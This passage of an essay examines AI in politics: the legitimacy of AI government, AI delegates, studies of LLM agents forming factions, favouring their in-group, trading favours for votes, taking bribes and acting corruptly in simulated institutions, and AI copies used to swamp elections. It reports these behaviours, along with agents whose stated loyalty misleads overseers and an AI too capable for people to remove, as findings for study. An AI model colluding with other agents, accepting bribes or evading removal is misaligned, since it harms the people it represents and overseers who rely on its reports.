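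Making bargaining too easy could also make politics unstable. Suppose three equal factions decide by majority vote how to share 90 units. A and B agree to take 45 each. C, which gets nothing, offers B 50 and keeps 40. A then offers C 45, and the cycle can continue forever because two factions can always gain by taking from the third. Krier expects delegates to settle on stable arrangements because constant renegotiation is burdensome, but his proposal depends on making negotiation easy. A and B could end the cycle by signing a binding promise to stay together, but that would combine them into one lasting faction.

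People who see their party as part of their identity might not want their delegates to bargain with the other side at all. Krier wants a delegate to reflect its owner's identity and values as well as her interests. If she would rather lose with her own side than win by bargaining with its enemies, a faithful delegate would refuse the bargain.

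## On what grounds would people accept an AI-run or AI-assisted government?

Krier's AI delegates would still need a state to define people's rights and enforce their contracts. If AI did most of that state's work, or made its decisions, people would need a reason to accept decisions that went against them. Legitimacy can mean the public's belief that a government has the right to rule or, for many philosophers, the right itself, and an AI government could have one without the other.

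### Three reasons to obey

Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) gives three grounds on which people accept a ruler. The first is tradition, where they obey a chief or king because people always have. The second is charisma, where they are devoted to one person, such as a prophet, warlord or party leader, who seems to have extraordinary gifts. The third is legality, where they obey whoever holds an office because they accept the law that created it and expect its holder to be competent. Real governments mix the three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought such beliefs mattered because they produce steadier obedience than self-interest or habit.

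Later theorists have argued more about whether legitimacy comes from how a government decides or from what it achieves. A voter whose party loses may accept the winner because the count was fair, or she may accept any government that keeps the hospitals open. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate, whereas a government judged only on procedure could do great harm and still be legitimate as long as it let everyone take part.

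| Kind of rule | Weber's ground | Why people accept a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tribal rule | Tradition, or charisma when a new leader rallies the group | The ruler is one of their own and came to power in a way the group accepts |
| Patronage | Often none, though some patrons inherit a traditional position | They get something from it themselves |
| Programmatic democracy | Legal rules | The process was fair, and the results are tolerable |
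| AI that carries out laws people have made | Legal rules | The same |
| AI that makes the laws itself | None at first | The results are good |

Patronage fits this scheme badly because it can work even if nobody respects the patron. Weber recalled asking American workers why they let politicians they despised govern them. They said they would rather have officials they could spit on than a caste of officials who spat on them, as in Germany. A party machine could win these workers' votes without persuading them that it deserved to rule, but it had to keep providing benefits.

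AI fits more easily into Weber's account of officials. His ideal civil servant carries out orders conscientiously and impartially, even when she thinks them wrong, whereas a politician takes a stand and answers for it personally. An AI that assessed taxes under a law passed by parliament could fit this ideal of a civil servant very well, and people could accept its decisions for the same reasons they accept a clerk's. Somebody else would have to answer for the law, much as Albania's Constitutional Court held that people, not Diella, exercise public power.

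People would need some other reason to accept an AI that chose the laws. It would have no tradition behind it, although people who grew up under it might come to obey it out of custom. Some might revere it as others have revered prophets, and everyone else would have to judge it by its results.

### The case that good results are enough

The philosopher David Estlund set out an argument for rule by experts, though he rejects it. If we judge a government by outcomes such as less crime and better health, the argument goes, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when the people who know more about how to achieve those outcomes make them. Danaher points out that the same reasoning supports handing decisions to software that outperforms people. It may even support AI better than it supports experts, because critics of expert rule have often replied that no group of people knows enough to deserve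 such power.

According to Joseph Raz's theory of authority, someone has authority over you if following their directions would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgement would. For example, farmers who share a river may each want a good harvest without draining it. If an AI's watering schedule achieves this and their own guesses don't, they have good reason to treat the schedule as binding, even if they can't follow the calculations.

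AI might also be fairer. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that software can protect minorities from officials' hunches about whom to investigate. Zarsky adds that some of the unease about such software may come from majorities who benefit from those hunches. Amsterdam's failed welfare program shows that software doesn't always provide this protection. Theories that judge governments by results also have current defenders, including Matthias Brinkmann, whose version Philosophy News calls "liberal instrumentalism".

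Estlund himself answers that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command. A doctor may know what you should eat, but she has no right to make you eat it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this answer to an AI far more capable than people, whose ability alone would not oblige anyone to obey it.

### When people can't follow the decisions

Danaher's objection concerns what he calls algocracy, a system of government in which software structures how people can act and take part. Such a system may still have human officials. He compares it to an Amazon warehouse. Warehouses used to keep books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode. This is more efficient, but no worker could find anything without the software. The workers know what the system is for but can't follow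 how it works.

Danaher fears that governments could reach the same point gradually, because each new program would improve results. If the state uses a program to find likely tax evaders, it must do more than tell citizens what the program does. To treat them as equals, it must let them examine and dispute the factors the program uses. Trade secrets, machine learning and layers of older software all make this hard. A human reviewer would help but would have to be an expert, so citizens would depend on experts instead. People with personal AI assistants might simply do what the assistants advised. Danaher notes that top chess players could be a handicap when teamed with computers, because they overruled the computer too often.

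The best reply is that people already accept many decisions they can't follow. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they notice when prices rise, and their representatives can change the bank's instructions. Similarly, citizens could choose an AI government's goals, check its results against them and dismiss it if it failed. Danaher regards today's reliance on experts as a compromise we should overcome if we can, but he doesn't show that this reliance makes existing governments illegitimate.

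He also published his argument in 2016, before chatbots could answer as many questions as a citizen wanted to ask. AI might draw more people into politics. When the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveyed people around the world, 77.2% said that an AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household would make them more likely to take part.

Rost argues that judging rulers by their record works only if the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. Suppose a vastly superior AI ordered painful cuts to prevent a disaster in thirty years. If the disaster never came, people couldn't tell whether the cuts had prevented it or whether there had been no danger. They might also be unable to remove from power an AI that could outwit them.

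This problem would be smaller if advanced AI governed only about as well as the best officials. Even if it governed far better, people could check its record on matters such as hospital deaths or late trains. The argument for accepting AI government because of its results is therefore strongest where those results are quick and visible, and weakest for long-term decisions, where superior foresight would be most useful.

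### What rulers owe the people they govern

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, judges power by three conditions: what it is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good results show only that power meets the first. Even a wise and kind dictator fails the other two, and Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow him just because he is a dictator.

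Citizens can't check how officials use power, or whether those officials have a right to it, unless somebody explains both. Lazar imagines a town that deputises 100 people as litter constables, chosen at random by a computer that keeps no record. None of them can prove they were appointed, so a passer-by has no reason to obey them, even though the town did appoint them.

Lazar argues that governments owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, because the community gives them their power. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. It calculated many of these debts by averaging people's incomes over time, a rule the government had no right to use. This came out only when people sued. Citizens need to know which rules and data a system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the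 data would reverse a decision, and who is responsible. A government can explain all this without describing the software's inner workings.

Lazar argues that government differs from medicine, where many people would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Trials can test a treatment, and a patient and her doctor usually want the same thing, but neither is reliably true of government. For example, if a judge jails a defendant before trial because software predicts that the defendant will commit a crime, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

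A defender of AI government could accept nearly all of Lazar's argument. Investigators can run one case through a program a thousand times, changing only the applicant's nationality, which they can't do with a minister. If an elected parliament authorised the AI, published its rules and could replace it, most of Lazar's demands would be met. His argument is a clearer case against secret or unauthorised power than against AI.

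It is harder to answer the objection that a country following an AI's opaque advice would govern itself less. Lazar describes someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. He thinks she governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. A defender of AI government has to reply that this loss can be worth it, for example if the AI halved hospital deaths. Lazar allows that good enough ends can justify illegitimate power, though something is still lost. He adds that such power is unlikely to be used wisely for long. The record of long-serving leaders supports him, but they had ambitions of their own, and an AI might not.

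A government could also claim to know what people want through AI, without holding a vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a government that learns the public's wishes from AI summaries of people's data and opinions. It argues that even accurate summaries couldn't replace elections, because legitimacy requires informed consent and an equal share of control. Even if an AI correctly predicted that a woman would vote yes, she would not have consented.

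### Would people believe it had the right to rule?

People might not accept an AI government even if it met the philosophers' conditions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats social media as a warning. Social media let far more people speak in public, but many of them came to ask why a few companies should set the rules. Meta created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and gives reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks such a board can make the decisions fairer but can't justify Meta's authority to make them. Hall has similar doubts about social contracts drafted by AI companies.

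Abiri also cites Tom Tyler's finding that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authority explains itself, listens and seems neutral. Abiri therefore suggests that where nobody can explain each decision, governments should publish what a system is meant to do, send short letters giving reasons in important cases and offer an impartial review.

The best-known polls on AI in government are out of date because they predate ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever talked to a capable AI. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. Lechterman's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2025) describes a 2021 poll by IE University, where he works, in which most Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some of their politicians. Chinese respondents were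 keener and Americans more cautious.

The Collective Intelligence Project has run a series of newer surveys called Global Dialogues. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* covers the fourth round, which surveyed 1,052 people in 68 countries. The Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* dates that round to May 2025. Nearly 38% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the ninth round, 36.6% of 1,103 people in 69 countries said this of elected representatives.

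The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The project's *Democracy and AI* gives the same figure for the separate question about better decisions, but that doesn't fit the other rounds and may be a mix-up.

| What people in the ninth round said | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | 36.6% |
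| They would most like an AI to help them understand community issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| They would most like another person to make community decisions for them | 8.4% |
| They would most like an AI to make community decisions for them | 3.7% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than people | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately than people | 70.6% |

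About ten times as many people thought AI could decide better as wanted it to decide. The comparison is rough, because one question was about representatives and the other was about community decisions and offered attractive alternatives. But it suggests that many people, like Estlund, distinguish ability from the right to rule. People were also more willing to let AI do clerical work. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules and answer quickly than attend a longer meeting in person.

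Some people seem to think results are enough. In the 2025 surveys, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The survey percentages don't describe any country's population, because respondents came from an online research panel, and in the ninth round 67% were under 35.

Legitimacy shows when people accept a decision that goes against them, so approval in a survey doesn't establish it. Nobody in these surveys had lost a benefit or a court case because of an AI's decision. Preferring a chatbot to politicians may also reflect dissatisfaction with politicians more than confidence in chatbots. In the ninth round, 48.7% said one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. In the 2025 index, 55% of people trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them, so support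 for an AI government might fall once people thought about who had built it.

Low approval doesn't show that people would reject an AI government, because they might come to accept one after years of living well under it, as they have accepted many institutions they never chose. A better test would give people the same unwelcome decision from an AI and from an official, with the same explanation and right of appeal, and compare how many complied with each.

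### If AI upset the balance between state and society

An AI government would also have to remain strong enough to govern but not so strong that nobody could restrain it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses freedoms, while one that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that fails to keep order or protect rights. The corridor is narrow because each side keeps trying to gain power and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them.

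Governments have adjusted to such changes before. Factories brought workers together, making mass movements easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies responded with social insurance and collective bargaining, which made more radical movements less appealing. Bullock and colleagues think the internet has strengthened society again, and link this to the Arab Spring and populism in Western democracies.

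AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by making the state too powerful or too weak. A state can regulate only what it can measure, and AI could let it track individual behaviour in real time. But if capable AI spread widely, companies, individuals and armed groups could gain powers that only states once had. Bullock and colleagues don't predict which will happen.

Both could happen at once, though the image of a corridor makes this hard to see. A state might watch every citizen closely and still be unable to control the company that supplied its AI. The only strong part of "society" would then be that company.

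A despotic state staffed by AI would need legitimacy less than states do now. Weber observed that a ruler needs a staff, who obey partly because they believe in his right to rule and partly for pay and honour. AI officials would need none of these, so the government could keep working after people had stopped believing in it. It might still pass laws and hold elections, but these would give people no real legal grounds for accepting it if the AI obeyed one person whatever the law said.

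The likely fallback is personal rule. Weber described lords who governed through slaves, household servants and favourites because such people had no power of their own and depended entirely on their master. Obedient AI officials would give a ruler a staff of this kind large enough to run a modern state. The ruler might claim legitimacy through charisma or a dynasty, but wouldn't have to convince many people.

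An absent state would lose legitimacy because it was no longer useful. Thomas Hobbes held that people owe a ruler obedience only while he protects them, and people whose government couldn't protect them would look for protection elsewhere. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* compares this to the decline of Rome, when power broke up into warring fiefdoms and security became private.

Rule by local groups is the more likely fallback here, especially where clans or religious communities already settle disputes, as the Nuer did without any government. Such groups could offer AI-run policing and courts along with a tradition that people already respect. Where these groups have mostly disappeared, people might buy protection from a company, and would probably feel no more loyalty to it than they do to an insurer. Personal rule could also return on a small scale, since a local commander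 who kept a district safe would have the kind of charismatic authority that Weber attributed to warlords.

Personal rule looks like the greater danger in rich countries, whose governments already have the police, records and legal power to take control of AI. The United States has shown that it can force a leading company to withdraw its models. Rule by local groups is more likely in countries whose governments struggle to collect taxes or keep order, especially if armed groups get capable AI before the police do.

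## Do AI agents form factions of their own?

Obedient AI officials would suit a ruler partly because they would owe nothing to one another. Whether AI agents would form loyalties to one another matters in democracies too. If the AI delegates that Krier imagines gave better terms to delegates from the same company, people's share of a bargain would depend on which company's AI they used. If agents ever held property or votes of their own, their factions would be political in the ordinary sense. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) also warns that agents working for rich users might regularly win scarce things such as appointment slots, and that researchers who studied one agent at a time could miss the pattern.

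AI agents have already formed a group outside the laboratory without instructions to do so. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board and took on roles that nobody had designed. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) describes how the agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and pressed one another to conform. A faction also needs a rival, and most of the evidence on rivalry comes from games that researchers designed.

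### Does a group's name matter, or what its members do?

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) adapted Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys for eighteen AI models, fifteen from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what each agent gave and received, along with the group names.

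Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, and Chen changed one condition at a time. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group's candidate minus the points it gave the other candidate. The label effect was the favouritism agents showed when they could see the group names but not the log. The history effect was the extra favouritism they showed when they could also see the log.

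In earlier experiments of this kind, agents divided points between two others and could keep none, so they sacrificed nothing by giving. Chen ran that version and another in which agents could keep points for themselves. In the first version, the label effect for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra was 9.57 points out of 10, so the model gave nearly everything to its own side because of a meaningless name. The history effect was only 0.43, since the label effect left little room for an increase. When the model could keep points, the label effect fell to 2.25 and the history effect rose to 7.75.

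The other models mostly followed the same pattern. All twelve OpenAI models with a large label effect lost much of it when giving had a cost. With that cost, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 models, and it extended to newcomers who had a group's name but no record. Chen suspects that a choice between two groups that costs the model nothing leads it to act out its membership. In one check, deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

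Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what agents learned from the logs. The table shows the resulting favouritism in points out of 10. Negative scores mean the agent favoured the outsider.

| What the invented log showed | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-6-astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favoured itself | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Everyone shared evenly | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
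| The agent's own group favoured the other group | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −3.23 |
| Each group favoured itself, but this groupmate had been mean to the agent and this outsider generous | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.02 |

Chen concludes that the agents conformed to what they had seen their group do and had no fixed loyalty to it. They even favoured outsiders if their own group had done so. In the last case, the eleven stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest still rewarded the groupmate.

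Like Chandra's Indian voters, Chen's stronger agents judged strangers by their group name but used the records of those they knew. If that holds more widely, good records of each agent's behavior would weaken factions among agents.

In the live games, gpt-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5 divided their points evenly. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, but only because it had started that way and then saw only even splits. When an invented log showed two groups that each favoured themselves, astra favoured its own group too, so it would probably become partisan in a society where other agents already were. Opus was more resistant to partisanship. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

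The same feedback can turn a slight preference into a strong one, because agents treat each round's favouritism as evidence of how their group behaves. For terra, the history effect was close to its maximum after two rounds.

### Can agents be lured away from their group?

In another experiment, Chen created three groups with unequal wealth and offered every agent a free move. Across 2,304 offers, agents running eight of the fifteen OpenAI models accepted none, and those running six others accepted at most 10%. Poor agents rarely moved to a richer group, and usually explained that members of their own group had supported them. They had little to gain materially by moving, though, because agents kept their existing wealth wherever they went.

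A personal invitation from the richest other group worked much better on weaker models. GPT-4o-mini accepted every time and GPT-4o accepted 93% of the time, but gpt-5.6-terra and several other strong models accepted at most 3% of the time. On 14 of 15 models, agents that moved soon favoured strangers from their new group over strangers from the old one.

Mistreatment drove agents out more reliably than wealth attracted them. When two members of an agent's own group persecuted it and the rest went along, agents on 14 of 15 models nearly always gave up three of their ten points to leave. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored victims' stated attachment better than an apology or the return of the stolen points.

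Agents' statements about their loyalty predicted their behavior poorly. When a rival group persecuted them, agents running gpt-4.1 never said they would leave, but all of them paid to leave when they got the chance. A government that asked its AI officials whether they were loyal could be misled in the same way.

### A label can split a team

Del Giudice and colleagues had groups of 9 to 25 agents play two voting games. The agents came from up to five families of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained from helping its own model family. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted members out one at a time, and each removal needed about two-thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

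The researchers looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt one another's votes, then compared these clusters with the model families. On their scale, 0 meant no more overlap than chance and 1 meant a perfect match. When agents couldn't see one another's family, the scores were 0.02 to 0.08. When they could, the scores rose to 0.24 to 0.53 in the leadership game and 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game.

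When the researchers shuffled the family names, agents still formed factions by the displayed name, siding mainly with apparent relatives rather than real ones. Colour labels had the same effect, so agents weren't just relying on what they knew about particular companies' models. They also weren't recognising relatives by writing style. A model found text from its own family slightly more predictable, but this didn't determine whose votes it followed.

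The groups split into factions only when they could see the labels, and the split made them less effective. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81% on average, and they needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text to decide. They also did worse on hard science questions with known answers.

A label alone mattered much more here than it did in Chen's games when giving meant a loss for the giver. One possible reason is that agents lost nothing personally by following a relative's vote, just as givers lost nothing in the other version of Chen's games. Nobody has yet tested whether the factions would break up if each agent had its own reward at stake.

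Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave each agent its own earnings and found that naming everyone's model did not change how often agents contributed to a shared fund. But agents in the mixed groups were already contributing 99–100% of the time, and cliques could have formed without affecting that figure.

### Do agents side with machines against people?

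In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients, where more for one meant less for the other. Agents favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of agents. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human.

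Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a rule about treating people fairly but apply it only when they believe they are dealing with a person. When agents were unsure whether they were, the bias could return. That would be a problem for Krier's proposal, in which an agent would nearly always face another agent acting for someone. It might treat the other agent as a rival machine, and the person represented by that agent would bear the loss. However, the agents making the choices in this experiment had nothing to lose, and Chen's results suggest that such a test exaggerates the effect of a label.

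Agents may also defer more to other machines than to people on questions of fact. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The figure rose to 17.4% when the models and the other participants were all labeled AI assistants, and was 11.8% when the others were labeled human. The difference between 11.8% and 13.3% could be chance, so the models deferred more to machines than they did without labels, but not clearly less to people.

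Arbitrary groups produced a larger gap. Models in a "Blue" group followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time. The lower figure came from rejecting Green rather than checking the answer. When one outsider gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, with the average across the different kinds of label rising from 16.7% to 21.4%.

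People can be far more tribal than this. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which people gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when their own group gave it, and 8% when another group did. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced errors and removed most of the differences between groups, but Soffer and colleagues warn that companies may choose cheaper models that don't reason first.

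Agents can take on human group loyalties as well. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each agent had an invented biography and heard from two others, one with a similar biography and one with a very different one. Agents that had first answered a question correctly were more likely to switch to a wrong answer if it came from the similar agent. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar one. These are older models, and removing the biographies greatly reduced the bias. But a delegate that reflected its owner's identity and values, as Krier wants, would have much the same information as a biography gives, so it might discount good offers or accurate facts from people unlike its owner.

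### Bribes, favours and votes

Very few experiments test whether AI agents trade favours for support. Three studies from 2026 come close, and only Seyedin and colleagues let agents exchange votes for rewards.

Each group of five agents paid into a shared fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally among them. Every five rounds, the group elected a manager, who could punish or reward members. When the manager received no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals, making 20.0 and 12.0 offers per 100 agent turns. When the manager earned five tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26.0, and three other models began to offer deals, but GPT-4o still offered none.

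This was clientelism on a small scale, and it was weak. Of the deals the researchers could trace from vote to reward, 18% held, voters broke 39%, and managers broke 33%. Unlike the Argentine party machines that Stokes studied, these agents seem to have found no reliable way to make each other keep a bargain. Managers still usually kept their posts because challengers split the opposing vote. Groups running a single model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48.

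The instructions told agents that candidates could send private deal messages, so the agents didn't invent vote-buying. Each version of the game ran only five times. The instructions allowed deals whether or not the manager had a salary, so the change in behaviour when the post became valuable is more informative than the number of deals.

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied bribery without votes. In their 4,320 games, five agents decided how much to pay into a shared fund. A leader could fine those who paid too little, and members could offer the leader points. When the leader was GPT-5.6 Luna and was told only to maximise its own earnings, it fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 if they had offered it a payment. Leaders told to put the group first imposed smaller fines but were also more lenient after an offer, with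 the average falling from 2.3 points to 0.7.

With Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members rarely offered bribes, and leaders often imposed heavier fines on those who did. But leaders sometimes fined members so much that the group lost more from the punishments than it gained from extra contributions.

Making contributions, offers and fines public did not reliably help. In the worst case, one member contributed nothing and offered the leader a single point each round. With self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders, this reduced the group's total earnings by 14.8% when the records were private and 22.0% when they were public. The other members may have learned from the public records that paying the leader worked, which would fit Chen's finding that agents copy the conduct they observe. Seyedin and colleagues found that most models broke fewer promises when everyone could see the manager's punishments,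 so openness may help only if someone acts on what it reveals, and no one in Baltaji and Varshney's games could remove a corrupt leader.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament in simplified governments. An AI judge looked for abuses of power and exchanges of value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed this kind of corruption in none of its runs under one set of institutions but in 60% of its runs under another. One small Qwen model did so in every run under all three sets. For most models, the institutions mattered a great deal, and corruption was less common where agents shared authority and oversight. The judge's categories are broad, however, and the study doesn't show how often an official exchanged a favour for political support.

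### Are the agents just repeating human stories?

In one experiment, pairs of AI agents played a game in which they came to agree on a name. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that researchers can't tell whether a group of agents has developed a new convention or is reproducing a result from its training data, which includes accounts of famous experiments. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that training data can distort such experiments, but argues that researchers can still observe real group dynamics.

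The objection is especially strong for games modelled on Tajfel's, because many textbooks describe his. Chen answers that an agent reciting Tajfel's result would favour its own group, whereas these agents favoured the other group after watching members of their own group do so. This is good evidence against simple recitation, but the models could still have learned conformity from human writing, which often describes people following the customs around them.

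How dependable the habit is matters more for politics than where it came from. A clerk who learned favouritism from his uncle, for example, still gives jobs to his cousins. A habit that depends on the wording of an agent's instructions matters less, because a small edit might remove it.

Some of these habits depend on how the game is worded. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the history effect for gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. Calling the groups "teams" raised the label effect to its maximum for two models when giving was free. The nine stronger models, however, showed a substantial history effect under all four wordings. Chen also cites an audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which found that 90% of studies of AI societies broke at least one principle of sound design.

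Researchers also don't always mean the same thing by a tribe. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had agents repeatedly decide whether to request a share of a limited resource, such as electricity. The paper reports three "tribes" (aggressive, conservative and opportunistic) and finds that the agents often did worse than if they had flipped coins. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, defines such a tribe as a self-organised faction, but agents can make similar requests without supporting one another.

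### What might carry over to future agents

The agents in these games had no lasting interests, because the points were worthless once a game ended and no agent had an owner who would gain or lose from the result. The experiments therefore don't test whether agents with long-term goals would form parties to pursue them. They do show that current models can come to favour their own group within a few rounds, and that some will sell lenient treatment or offer rewards for votes when the rules allow it.

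More capable models are not consistently more or less factional. Gpt-5.6-terra became far more partisan than gpt-4.1-mini after watching a divided society, but it was also much better at rewarding a generous outsider. Some of the newest models start out even-handed, though astra's response to an invented history suggests that this may not last when others behave badly. Testing a model among copies of itself can't show how it would behave among rivals.

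Hiding labels is the simplest remedy, and it worked completely in the games that Del Giudice and colleagues ran. It would be harder in politics, where an agent may need to know whose promise it is accepting and whom to hold responsible if the promise fails. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that a central system could keep the agents' identities for audits without showing them to other agents. Whoever ran that system would know who was dealing with whom, and could reveal or falsify labels.

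False labels could be politically useful because agents act on them. The politicians Chandra describes had to work with ethnic groups that people already recognised. But someone who controlled the instructions for a million agents could assign them to a new group in one sentence, then supply a false record showing that its members had always supported one another.

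## What happens to elections and coalitions if voters can be copied?

Giving a million AI agents a common loyalty gains no votes, because no country lets AI vote. That could change if people came to believe that some AIs had interests of their own, or if AIs became powerful enough to demand the vote. Goldstein and Salib point out that human voters take a lot of resources to produce, and that parents have little control over their children's detailed political opinions. Someone with enough computers could make AI voters quickly and choose their preferences.

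### The price of a majority

Suppose 100 million people all vote the same way. Someone who wants the opposite result needs 100,000,001 copies of an AI that shares his view. If each costs $10 to make and run until polling day, they would cost about $1 billion in total. Real electorates are divided, so reversing a result would cost much less. If people split 52 million to 48 million, 4,000,001 copies voting with the losing side would be enough. They would cost about $40 million, roughly half of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026.

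The $10 is an invented figure, and the real price could be lower. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can keep building hardware for digital minds as long as the minds' work pays for it. A company with a large AI workforce that paid for itself would therefore get the copies' votes at no extra cost.

A rival could respond by making copies too. If one side made 1 billion and the other 1.2 billion, the gap would be 200 million, twice the human electorate. Humans could still vote, but they couldn't change the result even if they all voted the same way. The election would work like an auction in which both sides pay for their bids, in this case by buying copies, but only the higher bidder gets anything.

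Copying voters would let money decide elections, as vote-buying does, but it isn't clientelism, in which voters get something for their votes. A party that buys votes needs brokers to watch the voters it pays, and those voters can hold out for a better price. Copying removes both limits, because manufactured voters share their maker's goals and ask for nothing in return.

Unlike copying a voter, buying a vote also takes one away from the opponent, so the buyer needs only 50,000,001 of the 100 million votes. At $10 a copy, copying becomes cheaper once people charge more than about $20 for a vote.

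Goldstein and Salib warn that buying elections this way would destroy democracy's main benefits. A leader who could manufacture supporters would not need to win them with public goods. The vote would also stop being a credible commitment to share wealth, because the rich could later create enough new voters to outvote the poor.

### Hanson's clans

The copies discussed so far have only their maker's politics. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) considers copies that are people with lives of their own. He imagines that engineers scan human brains and run models of them on computers. Each model, which he calls an em, has the memories and habits of the person it came from. Employers would want many copies of the best workers, so he expects most wages to go to the copies of about 1,000 people. He calls all the copies of one person a clan, and each clan would have a single name,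 such as John.

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or an identical twin. Clan members would know one another very well and could also have money at stake. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had suggested that investors might lend to a whole family of copies, or refuse to lend to any copy after one had deliberately defaulted. Courts could also hold every copy responsible for what any of them did. Each copy would then have good reason to keep the others honest. In the later book, clans raise money, accept liability, bargain over wages and take part in politics as units. To stay united, they avoid situations where members would argue or compete.

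Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly and considers weighting votes by speed instead. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person costs about a thousand times as much to run. If every em had one vote, a clan could replace that fast em with a thousand slow ones and get a thousand votes for the same money. Weighting votes by speed removes this advantage but requires intrusive monitoring. Votes would also still be proportional to spending on hardware, so rich clans would have most of them.

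Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities. Suppose the Johns have 40% of the votes, the Marys 35% and the Anns 25%. Any two clans make a majority, so the Anns have as much bargaining power as the Johns. Hanson thinks these coalitions would consume resources through lobbying and constant change, and that ems would look for ways to limit them. Some cities might commit to following decision markets, in which speculators bet on what each policy would achieve. Strong rulers would also be easier to sustain, partly because a ruler could fill the most sensitive posts with short-lived copies of himself.

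The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that clans would be this independent. In a critique for Econlib (2016), he argues that employers would copy the most docile workers they could find, and that humans would own nearly everything and stay in charge, much as shareholders do. When a reader made a similar point in the comments, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and asked how much control shareholders really have over public companies. If Caplan is right, clans would have no politics of their own. But if docile copies could vote, they would be useful to anyone who wanted to buy an election.

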